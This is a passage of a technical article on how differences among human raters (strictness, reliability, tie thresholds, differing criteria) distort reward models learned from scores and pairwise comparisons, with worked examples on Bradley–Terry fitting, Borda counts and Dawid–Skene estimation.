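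The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When they chose between answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When they scored the answers separately, the gains over using no reward model were 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for choices, so training on choices no longer had an advantage.

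### The same experts in both formats

A study of Chinese paintings avoids comparing different people by collecting both scores and pairwise judgments from the same specialists. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The specialists worked in panels of five, each judging 50 paintings of one type. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5, and at least two days later compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

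The specialists used the scale very differently, even though they had reference paintings for each level in view. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The panels saw different paintings, which could explain part of the range in means but little of the range in extreme scores.

They agreed more when they compared paintings:

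| Agreement within a panel | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa for individual verdicts on the same pairs | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same verdict | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Kendall's W for complete rankings | 0.697 | 0.795 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among several raters, and Kendall's W is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically. Comparing W favours the pairwise format, because each expert's pairwise ranking used about 24 comparisons per painting, while the ranking from scores used only one score per painting. The experts spent roughly 108 hours on comparisons and seven on scores. Kappa is calculated from single verdicts and still shows a modest advantage for the pairwise format. The experts had also seen every painting before they began comparing, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge could have helped.

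Comparing did not make the experts uniform. One never called a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

### Why comparisons seem to solve the problem

The usual argument for asking raters to choose rather than score has three premises:

1. A rater's score is the quality of the response plus a personal offset, u + b_j.
2. A rater who has to choose picks the response to which they would give the higher score.
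3. One person judges both responses at the same time, so the offset is the same for both.

The difference between the two scores is then (u_1 + b_j) − (u_2 + b_j) = u_1 − u_2, so the offset cancels and the choice depends only on quality. A moving reference point cancels in the same way. Even without a constant offset, the order is preserved as long as the rater always gives better responses higher scores. Yoav Freund and colleagues made this argument for film recommendations in 2003, noting that viewers often use "completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences".

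The argument holds for strict raters like Ana, and it is the best reason to collect comparisons. It fails for Ben and Eva, who rank answers differently because they weigh errors and strengths differently.

Differences in scale use cancel only if choices contain no error, or if the error occurs before a rater compresses her opinions. Chloe misjudges quality and then compresses the result. Halving her opinions of both responses does not change which is higher, so her choices are as reliable as anyone's. If she compressed her opinions first and the error came afterwards, the error would be larger relative to the difference she is trying to report. With a quality difference of 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, a rater with a slope of 1 picks the better response with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and one with a slope of 0.5 does so with probability σ(1) = 0.73. This difference in slope remains in the data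 after the offsets cancel.

Comparisons can also add an offset that depends on a response's position on the screen. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but raters may also have favoured the response they read last. A preference of that kind does not cancel out, because it applies to only one of the two responses.

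### Different thresholds for a tie

Raters also differ in how much better one response must be before they name it the winner instead of calling a tie. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so a developer who uses it must forbid them, drop them or count each as half a win for both responses.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *iSplit LBI*, give every rater a personal threshold λ_j. If raters share the quality u, the rule is:

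- choose response 1 if u_1 − u_2 + error is greater than λ_j
- choose response 2 if it is less than −λ_j
- otherwise call a tie

With Bradley–Terry errors, two raters who both see a difference of 1 but have different thresholds would judge as follows:

| Threshold | Chooses the better response | Calls a tie | Chooses the worse response | Better response's share once ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
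| 0.2 | 69.0% | 7.9% | 23.1% | 74.9% |
| 1.5 | 37.8% | 54.7% | 7.6% | 83.3% |

These raters still differ after their ties are dropped. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining choices would estimate a quality difference of 1.09 from the first rater and 1.60 from the second, although the true difference is 1 for both. The second rater, who often calls a tie, chooses only when the difference seems large and so looks more reliable.

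Whether this happens in practice depends on how ties arise. As *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains, the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1970 to allow for them. In Davidson's version, the probabilities of choosing response 1, choosing response 2 and calling a tie are proportional to

exp(u_1), exp(u_2) and ν·exp((u_1 + u_2)/2)

A larger ν makes ties more likely but leaves the odds of choosing the first response over the second at exp(u_1 − u_2). If this model is right, dropping ties does no harm. Zhao and colleagues use the model as one of two ways to turn comparisons into scores, but they don't fit a separate ν for each expert, even though the experts' tie rates varied widely.

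Both models predict more ties between responses of similar quality. This happens on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across all pairs of chatbots and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. We can't tell from this pattern which model is right. A better test would be whether people who call many ties are also more accurate when they do pick a winner.

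Wang and colleagues removed the threshold by forbidding ties, so that raters would look more closely at small differences. The rule seems to have produced some extra information, since the combined choices still favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But a rater who sees no difference must then choose by chance or habit, for example by taking the second response.

### When scores contain more than the ranking

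Comparisons discard the size of the scores, on the assumption that it can't be trusted without knowing how each rater uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this assumption false in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Their theorem lets each rater use any scoring rule, even one an adversary chose, as long as the rater gives better items higher scores.

The simplest case has two items and two raters. Each rater scores one item, assigned at random. Neither rater compares the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Always choosing the item with the higher score may be no better. Suppose answers A and B are worth 9 and 7, and the raters are Ana, who takes off two points, and a lenient rater who adds one. If Ana scores A, it gets 7 and B gets 8, so the higher score belongs to the worse answer. If she scores B, it gets 5 and A gets 10, so choosing the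 higher score is also right half the time.

| Who scores what | Score for A | Score for B | Which answer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana scores A, the lenient rater scores B | 7 | 8 | B, by 1 |
| The lenient rater scores A, Ana scores B | 10 | 5 | A, by 5 |

The higher score always comes from the lenient rater, so it identifies the better answer only half the time. But the better answer leads by more when it is ahead than it trails by when it is behind. Wang and Shah exploit this by choosing the higher-scored item with probability

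(1 + w(d))/2

where d is the gap between the scores and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With w(d) = d/(1 + d), a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.75 and a gap of 5 gives 0.917. In the first row of the table the method is right 25% of the time, in the second 91.7%, and on average 58.3%.

The proof is short. Let g_1 and g_2 be the two scoring rules and let item 1 be the better one. Its lead is g_1(u_1) − g_2(u_2) under one assignment and g_2(u_1) − g_1(u_2) under the other. The sum of these is

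[g_1(u_1) − g_1(u_2)] + [g_2(u_1) − g_2(u_2)]

Both brackets are positive because each rater gives the better item a higher score. So if the better item gets the lower score under one assignment, it must lead by a larger gap under the other. The method gives large gaps more weight than small ones, so it is right more than half the time overall.

Wang and Shah also prove that the random element is necessary to guarantee beating guessing, because any fixed rule is wrong at least half the time under some scoring rules. They extend the method to longer lists in which each rater scores two items. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, the extended method recovers the exact order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

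The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the raters' offsets differed by 100 points instead of three, the method would be right only 50.01% of the time. It is also less accurate than choosing the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In one simulation with perfectly calibrated raters, it was right about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. With one biased rater, it was right about 55% of the time.

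The theorem also does not show that developers should stop asking for comparisons. If one person can judge both items without error, that person's ranking is enough to tell which is better. Wang and Shah had careful work in mind, such as reviewing scientific papers. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may not even match their own rankings, and that rankings are often easier to give. The theorem does refute the claim that scores from differently calibrated raters contain no information beyond their order.

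### Calibration through shared items

Much larger gains are possible if raters' scoring rules have a simple form. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, look for the item qualities and scoring rules that explain all the scores with the smallest errors. In the simplest version, each reviewer's rule is a straight line:

s_ij = a_j(u_i + error_ij) + b_j

The method minimizes the sum of squared errors. Tan and colleagues consider the case where each reviewer's scores are an exact linear function of the items' true qualities. They prove that the method is then guaranteed to recover those qualities, up to the choice of zero point and unit, if and only if the reviewers can be merged into a group that has covered every item. Each reviewer starts as a separate group, and two groups merge whenever they have at least two items in common.

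Two shared items are necessary because a line has two unknowns, its slope and its offset. Suppose Ana and Chloe both score answers A and B, but only Chloe scores C. Ana gives A and B a 7 and a 5, and Chloe gives them a 7 and a 6. A two-point difference for Ana is a one-point difference for Chloe, so Chloe's 4 for answer C corresponds to a 1 from Ana. If they had only answer A in common, their scales would have looked identical, and Chloe's 4 would have been treated as a 4 from Ana.

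Real scores contain errors, so two shared items give only a rough estimate. In Tan and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the method picked the best papers more accurately than average scores did. But John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, tried normalizing real reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful", as quoted by Wang and Shah. A reviewer who scores only a handful of papers provides too little data to estimate even two numbers well.

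### Training on scores, choices or both

Wang and colleagues used matched data to compare reward models trained on helpfulness scores with reward models trained on choices weighted by preference strength, and the two gave almost equal results on RewardBench. They conclude that the feedback format matters little as long as training uses the strength of each preference.

However, this was not a comparison of absolute with relative judgments, because the raters saw both responses while scoring them and chose between them immediately afterwards. Each response could have served as the reference point for the other in both formats, and the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference.

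The two formats still worked better together. Wang and colleagues trained the score-based model further on choices, which raised its RewardBench result from 93.0 to 93.7, and extrapolating from the change in its parameters produced their best model. The improvement depended on using the strength of each preference in training. Further training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the winner, lowered the result to 92.7. But strength labels bring back the problem of scale use, since one rater may choose "slightly better" where another would choose "much better".

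RewardBench also doesn't measure one drawback of training on choices, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. The best model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and had no fixed meaning, so they could not be compared between prompts. The rewards from the model trained on scores mostly stayed within the raters' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can use such a model to discard every answer below a chosen quality, including both answers to a prompt if both are bad.

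## What pooling does to the learned reward

Suppose all raters share the same opinion u of each response, so any error in the learned reward comes from their strategies rather than their values. The harm from pooling then depends on which strategies they use, which responses each rater judges, and whether they give scores or make choices.

### Scores from strict and lenient raters

A reward model fitted by squared error learns the mean of the scores that each response received. If rater j's score is a_j·u_i + b_j + error, the fitted reward is

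r_i = ā_i·u_i + b̄_i + average error

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average slope and offset of the raters who scored response i. If the same raters score every response, these averages never change, and apart from random error the reward is a straight-line function of quality. The order of the responses survives, and so do the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

Usually different people score different responses. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 6 and 5, and a strict rater scores two points too low while a lenient rater scores one point too high. If the strict rater scores the better answer and the lenient rater scores the worse one, the scores are 4 and 6, so the worse answer gets the higher score. If they swap, the scores are 7 and 3. When a developer assigns raters at random, both cases are equally likely, so the expected scores are 5.5 and 4.5, which preserves the true gap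 of one point.

Random assignment therefore turns offsets into noise. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points in a single score, but only 0.15 points in the mean of 100 scores. Those 100 scores can be for different answers, because a reward model also averages over answers with similar features.

More data does not help when raters are assigned according to the type of answer. If the strict rater scores all the formal answers and the lenient rater all the chatty ones, the reward model learns that a chatty answer deserves three points more than an equally good formal one. Collecting more scores in the same way only makes that estimate more precise.

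### Choices by raters with different slopes

Offsets cancel when raters choose between two responses, but differences in slope can remain. So can differences in the rationality parameter β_j, which has the same place in the formula. If the responses differ in quality by Δu, the share of choices that favour the better one is an average over raters:

p(Δu) = (1/n) Σ_j σ(a_j·Δu)

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues use the same kind of average for people who want different things, and prove that no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce that average exactly.

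If all slopes are positive, every term in the sum is above one half, so the better response gets the higher reward. The sum also rises with Δu, so larger differences in quality still produce larger fitted gaps, but the gaps are not proportional to those differences. The table shows the gap that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to each pair alone if two raters, with slopes of 3 and 0.5, judged every pair equally often.

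| True difference in quality | Choices for the better response | Fitted gap | Gap if both raters had the average slope, 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 1.85 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.30 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 2.76 | 7.00 |

A quality difference four times as large produces a fitted reward gap only about twice as large. Once the difference exceeds 1, the reliable rater nearly always picks the better response, so only the unreliable rater's choices still change much. For large differences, each extra point of quality adds about 0.5, the unreliable rater's slope, to the fitted gap.

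This distortion comes from fitting the logistic curve σ to choices that follow a flatter curve. In principle, a developer could estimate the curve along with the reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention recent work on a model that does not assume the curve's shape.

Pooling does more harm when some raters have negative slopes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers experts who share one reward but whose slopes may be negative, which means some systematically choose the worse option. If one rater has a slope of 1 and another a slope of −1, the pooled share is 50% for every pair, and the reward model learns nothing about which option is better.

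### How the order can reverse

Positive slopes preserve the order only if the same mix of raters judges every pair. Suppose answers B, A and C have qualities 2, 1 and 0. A rater with a slope of 3 compares A with C, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 compares B with C.

| Comparison | True difference | Rater's slope | Choices for the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 3 |
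| B with C | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 1 |

With C fixed at 0, the fit gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1. Both raters usually chose the better answer, and neither ever preferred A to B, but the fitted model ranks A above B. Unlimited data of this kind would give the same result.

Pooling can similarly distort how the reward model weighs features of answers. If careful raters judge most of the pairs that differ in accuracy, and hurried raters judge most of the pairs that differ in clarity, the model will give accuracy too much weight relative to clarity.

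Direct comparisons between A and B would help. If the rater with a slope of 0.5 compared A with B as often as the other pairs, B would win 67.7% of its comparisons on average and A 66.5%, so B would narrowly rank first.

Even when the same mix of raters judges every collected pair, the learned reward can rank answers in the wrong order if some pairs are missing. For example, suppose four answers have qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the developer collects only three pairs: 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 0 with 3. If raters with slopes of 3 and 0.5 both judge each pair, the answer of quality 2 gets a reward of 1.31 + 1.31 = 2.62, while the best answer gets only 2.30. The pooled curve flattens as the quality gap grows, so two gaps of 1 add up to more reward than a single gap of 3.

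The data could reveal the problem in only one of the two reversals. When the same mix of raters judges every pair, the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if B usually beats A and A usually beats C, then B beats C at least as often as B beats A and at least as often as A beats C. The example with A, B and C breaks this rule because B beats C less often than A does. Fang and colleagues cite statistical tests for such violations. The four-answer example satisfies the rule, so these tests would not detect the problem there.

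### Why Bradley–Terry fitting ranks by Borda count

Raters who weight errors and strengths differently can prefer opposite answers, so no assumption about slopes is enough to predict which answer the pooled model will favour. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* that determines this. The theorem covers any "hidden context", their term for whatever affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or strategy.

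The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. The theorem states that the fitted model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts, provided that:

- the developer has unlimited data
- every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison
- the model can give each response any reward at all, while a real reward model has to compute it from the text
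- the developer minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, if necessary with a small penalty on large rewards so that a minimum exists.

The proof uses the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. Without the penalty, this means that for every response a

Σ_c σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where c runs over the other responses and p(a, c) is the share of choices for a over c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is its actual number, which is proportional to its Borda count. Now suppose that a has a higher Borda count than b but no higher reward. The model then predicts that a does no better than b against every other response, and wins at most half of their direct comparisons. So a's predicted wins cannot exceed b's, although its actual wins do, and this contradicts the equation. The penalty does not change the argument.

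Pooling can affect even raters who share values, such as Ben, who marks only errors, and Eva, who counts only strengths. Suppose their scoring rules and shared standard of quality are the same as before, 60% of raters judge like Eva and 40% like Ben, and each rater chooses the answer they would score higher.

| | Long answer (4 strengths, 2 errors) | Short answer (1 strength, 0 errors) | Poor answer (0 strengths, 1 error) |
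|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Eva's score | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben's score | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Mean score | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley–Terry reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The long answer is best by everyone's values and beats each of the others 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model still ranks the short answer first, because all raters choose it over the poor one, which raises its average win rate. If the developer removed the poor answer from the data, the long answer would rank first.

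Regression on scores ranks responses by their mean score, so it puts the long answer first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that minimizing squared error always recovers the average of raters' utilities, and that Bradley–Terry fitting gives the same order if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response. But regression succeeds here only because most raters judge like Eva. If 60% judged like Ben, the mean scores would be 6.4 for the long answer and 7.6 for the short one.

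Borda count also has an advantage when raters use the scale differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it effectively replaces each rater's utility for a response with the share of responses that the rater ranks below it. A rater with extreme scores therefore has no more influence than one with moderate scores. For the same reason, Borda count gives little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. In their example, a chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for poor students because most of its users are rich.

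No method of fitting comparisons can recover the average utility in general. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response b is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Raters choose b half the time in both populations, so the data are identical.

The theorem also explains why raters can gain by misreporting. In the example with Ben and Eva, raters who want the long answer to win can rate the poor answer above the short one. If slightly more than 20% of all raters did this, the long answer would have the highest Borda count. Raters who share values have less reason to misreport, since they want the same answer to win, but a rater who knew that colleagues marked only errors might misreport to compensate.

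### Disagreements that no single reward can fit

Raters who attend to different criteria can produce a cycle in the pooled preferences. Suppose three raters look mainly at accuracy, completeness and clarity, and rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. To match these results, each winner's reward would have to exceed the loser's by log 2 ≈ 0.69. No set of rewards can do this, because the three differences (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08.

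A larger reward model would not solve this. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into embedding loss, which arises when the model's internal representation treats different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which arises when no set of rewards fits the pooled choices. A richer representation tells more answers apart, which reduces embedding loss but can expose more cycles and increase agreement cost. In experiments on one synthetic and three real datasets, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

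If raters share one quality u and differ only in their positive slopes, they cannot produce a majority cycle, because every rater is more likely to choose the answer with higher u. A clear majority cycle in a large dataset is therefore evidence that raters use different criteria or want different things.

### Learning a distribution instead of one number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect such conflicts. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of possible utilities. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The loss when a rater prefers a to b is

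−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that sometimes wins and sometimes loses against similar opponents gets a large s. Another version divides the range of utilities into ten levels and gives a probability for each.

To summarize a whole dataset, they compute

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

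A low r² indicates that much of the variation in utility comes from something the model cannot see.

They tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which made it possible to tell from the prompts which criterion the raters had used. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Its labels matched the human ones 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

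| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without data on which criterion applied to which label. The researchers then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The distributional models did worse when the researchers compared means, at 30.5% and 32.1%. When they compared a pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of each distribution, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed between 66% and 69% throughout.

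This result concerns two criteria that the researchers knew conflicted. If the spread comes from feedback strategies, caution is harder to justify, because it penalizes a response for dividing raters who may want the same system. Some strategies also don't affect the spread at all. Strictness, for example, doesn't change raters' choices, so it cannot widen a distribution fitted to those choices.

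When comparisons are anonymous, a learned distribution also can't always show how raters' preferences differ. Suppose half the raters in one group rank three answers B-A-C and half rank them C-A-B, so A is everyone's second choice. In another group, half rank them A-B-C and half C-B-A, so B is everyone's second choice. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, so no method could tell the groups apart from these comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that rankings of at least three responses are necessary to identify rater types in such data.

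### What happens when raters want different things

Shirali and colleagues study raters with different reward functions and aim to learn the average of those rewards. They prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn even the order of the average rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that when users are unlabelled and may each supply only one comparison, a developer cannot sort them into groups and fit a reward to each group.

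They also show how sensitive pooled fitting is to the choice of responses. In one example, two equally common types of user judge three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, pooled fitting ranks response 2 first, which has the highest average reward, but at 4% it ranks response 1 first. The ranking also depends on how reliably users' choices follow their rewards. With equal sampling, pooled fitting ranks response 1 first, but if everyone's rewards count half as much in their choices, it ranks response 2 first.

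Raters with shared values and different slopes are a special case of this model, with rewards of a_j·u. Their average reward is ā·u, which ranks responses in the same order as u. The impossibility result does not apply to this ranking, because when the same mix of raters judges every pair, the majority always favours the better response. The result can still apply to raters who weight criteria differently, like Ben and Eva, even if they share the same values.

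Information about who made each choice can reduce the distortion. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation for the pooled share of choices:

p ≈ σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·V

Here m is the average reward difference and V is its variance between raters. The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the share toward 50% and makes the reward difference look too small. Ordinary fitting ignores the second term. To estimate V, a developer needs only pairs of judgments from the same person. For the raters with slopes of 3 and 0.5, a reward difference of 1 gives a pooled share of 78.8%. If the two were equally reliable, one person judging the same two responses twice would choose the better one both times in 62% of cases. The actual figure is 65%, and the excess shows that the raters differ in reliability.

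If every type of rater judges every pair, the developer can do better by keeping only the unanimous verdicts. For the two raters above, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours the better response are

exp(3·Δu) × exp(0.5·Δu) = exp(3.5·Δu)

The fitted gap is then 3.5 times the true difference, whatever its size, so the proportions are right again. But this discards the pairs on which the two raters disagree, which make up 39% of pairs when the quality difference is 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss function of this kind that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer must ignore all the pairs on which raters disagree. They conclude that developers would have to train separate reward models to use those pairs.

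### When distorted gaps matter

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward gets the same answer after any distortion that preserves the ranking. But a reversal like the one between A and B would lead to the wrong choice.

Training a language model on the reward is different. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

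π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

so the gap between two rewards determines how much more often the trained model gives one answer than the other. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, they differ in quality by 4, and τ is 0.5. With the fitted gap of 2.76 from the two raters above, the trained model gives the worse answer about once for every 250 times it gives the better one. If every point of quality were worth 1.31, as the first point is, the gap would be 5.24 and the worse answer would appear about once for every 36,000 times. Changing τ would rescale all the gaps together, but could not restore their proportions.

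Reversals become more harmful in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that policy training can amplify any distortion a reward model has learned. In the example where A gets a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, a model trained with the same τ would give the worse answer, A, about 55 times as often as B.

Offsets that apply to a whole prompt are harmless under this formula. If a strict rater scores all the answers to medical questions, every answer to a given question loses the same amount, and the probabilities do not change. Offsets matter when they differ between answers to the same prompt. Unequal slopes matter across prompts, because the reward gaps between answers are larger on topics with reliable raters, so training pushes the model further on those topics.

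Gaps also matter when a system adds up rewards over many steps, as in robotics. Suppose one route gains 3 points of quality in a single step and another gains 1 point in each of two steps. The first route is better, by 3 to 2, but rewards taken from the fitted gaps give it a total of 2.30 and the second route 2.62. If routes differ in length, the zero point matters too, since adding 1 to every reward favours the longer route. The problem with gaps also arises when a developer adds a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety.

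### Experiments with simulated raters

Simulations can test these effects because the researcher knows the true reward. An influential early example is a set of robot control tasks by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*. Simulated teachers compared short segments of behaviour, such as a robot walking or pressing a button, and the learned reward then trained the robot. All the teachers had the same true reward but reported it differently:

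- The oracle always chose the segment with the higher total reward.
- The stochastic teacher chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1.
- The mistaken teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher gave no answer if both segments were poor.
- The tying teacher called segments equal if their totals were close.
- The myopic teacher gave more weight to the end of each segment.

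Two learning algorithms performed fairly well with the oracle, the skipping teacher and the tying teacher, but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, they performed better with the skipping and tying teachers than with the oracle.

The mistaken teacher's errors do not change which segment wins most comparisons, but they do change the gaps between the segments' learned rewards. For any pair taken alone, the fitted gap is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, however much the segments differ. This could partly explain the poor results, since these tasks add rewards over time. The limited number of comparisons could also contribute, because some wrong labels will not average out.

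Lee and colleagues changed one habit at a time, so every robot learned from one kind of teacher. Their results show which habits are harmful alone, but not what happens when a developer pools raters with different habits. *DxHF* (2025) runs similar simulations with text. It uses a language model to imitate four annotators who judge differently, including one who compares individual claims instead of whole answers, and varies how reliably each picks the better text.

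*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) comes closer to testing pooling under shared values. In its simulations, every rater usually ranks the better of two items higher, but some do so more reliably than others. Zhang and Chen compared Bradley–Terry fitting with their own method, MASTER, which looks for the ranking that agrees with the most individual verdicts. The table gives the share of pairs each method put in the wrong order, with 500 items and about two comparisons per pair.

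| How raters choose | Bradley–Terry | MASTER |
|---|---|---|
| The better item wins with a probability drawn at random between 55% and 95% | 3.10% | 0.49% |
| Raters distinguish items in the same half of the ranking more easily than items in different halves | 5.39% | 0.32% |
| All raters follow one Bradley–Terry model | 1.75% | 3.02% |

Bradley–Terry fitting performed best when its assumptions held and clearly worse when they did not. Some of its errors became less frequent as the simulations grew, so those errors came from limited data.

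The errors were larger when raters ranked three to five items at a time, usually from the same half of the list, and judged the better half much less consistently. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, put 18.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for MASTER. A direct Borda count got 35.5% wrong. It did about as badly when all raters followed one Plackett–Luce model, because an item's win rate is a poor guide to its quality if it is mostly compared with items of similar quality.

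MASTER avoids these problems by using only the direction of each verdict, so it ranks items without measuring how far apart they are. It also ranks a fixed list of items and cannot score a new answer, which a reward model must do throughout training.

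## Models of rater reliability and their limits

If a dataset records who made each judgment, a developer can try to estimate how reliable each rater is and take that into account. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the raters' error rates and the right answers from the same labels, even though each estimate depends on the other. In their example, five anaesthetists had used a four-point scale to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery.

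### The Dawid–Skene model

The model gives each item a true category t, which nobody observes, and gives each rater a confusion matrix:

C_j(t, k) = P(rater j gives label k, if the true category is t)

The matrix has a row for each true category and a column for each label. The diagonal contains the rater's chances of being right, and the other entries show which mistakes the rater makes. If π_t is the share of items in category t, and raters err independently of one another once the true category is fixed, the probability of all the labels y_ij that item i received is

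Σ_t π_t · Π_j C_j(t, y_ij)

The method looks for the shares and matrices that make the observed labels most probable. It alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation–maximization (EM):

1. Use the current matrices to calculate the probability γ_i(t) that item i belongs to category t. This is proportional to π_t · Π_j C_j(t, y_ij).
2. Use these probabilities to recalculate the matrices. C_j(t, k) is the sum of γ_i(t) over the items that rater j labelled k, divided by the sum over all the items that rater j labelled. The new π_t is the average of γ_i(t) over all items.

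Suppose Ana, Chloe and a lenient rater called Finn mark 12 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on the quality of every answer, and each accepts the answers they would score above 5. Ana takes off two points, so she accepts only answers with a quality above 7. Chloe halves each answer's distance from 5, which doesn't move any answer from one side of 5 to the other, so she accepts those with a quality above 5. Finn adds a point, so he accepts those with a quality above 4.

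A common way to start is to set the probability that an answer is acceptable to the share of raters who accepted it.

| Number of answers | Ana | Chloe | Finn | Probability acceptable, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 0 | 0 |

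The starting probabilities add up to 8 acceptable answers and 4 unacceptable ones. Chloe accepted the first eight answers in the table, whose probabilities add up to 7, so she accepts 7/8 of acceptable answers. The same calculation for the other entries gives these matrices:

| | Accepts an acceptable answer | Rejects an unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5/8 | 1 |
| Chloe | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| Finn | 1 | 1/4 |

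The other step then updates the probabilities. For the three answers that only Ana rejected, the two possibilities are

acceptable: 2/3 × 3/8 × 7/8 × 1 = 0.219
unacceptable: 1/3 × 1 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.063

The probability that such an answer is acceptable is therefore 0.219/(0.219 + 0.063) = 0.78. Further rounds move the probabilities for the two uncertain groups toward 1 and 0, until the inferred truth matches Chloe's labels. Judged against those labels, Ana rejects three of the eight acceptable answers, and Finn accepts three of the four unacceptable ones. The method has identified a strict rater and a lenient one without being given any right answers. But the inferred standard for an acceptable answer is just the middle rater's standard. If the panel gained two more raters as strict as Ana, the inferred standard would move to theirs.

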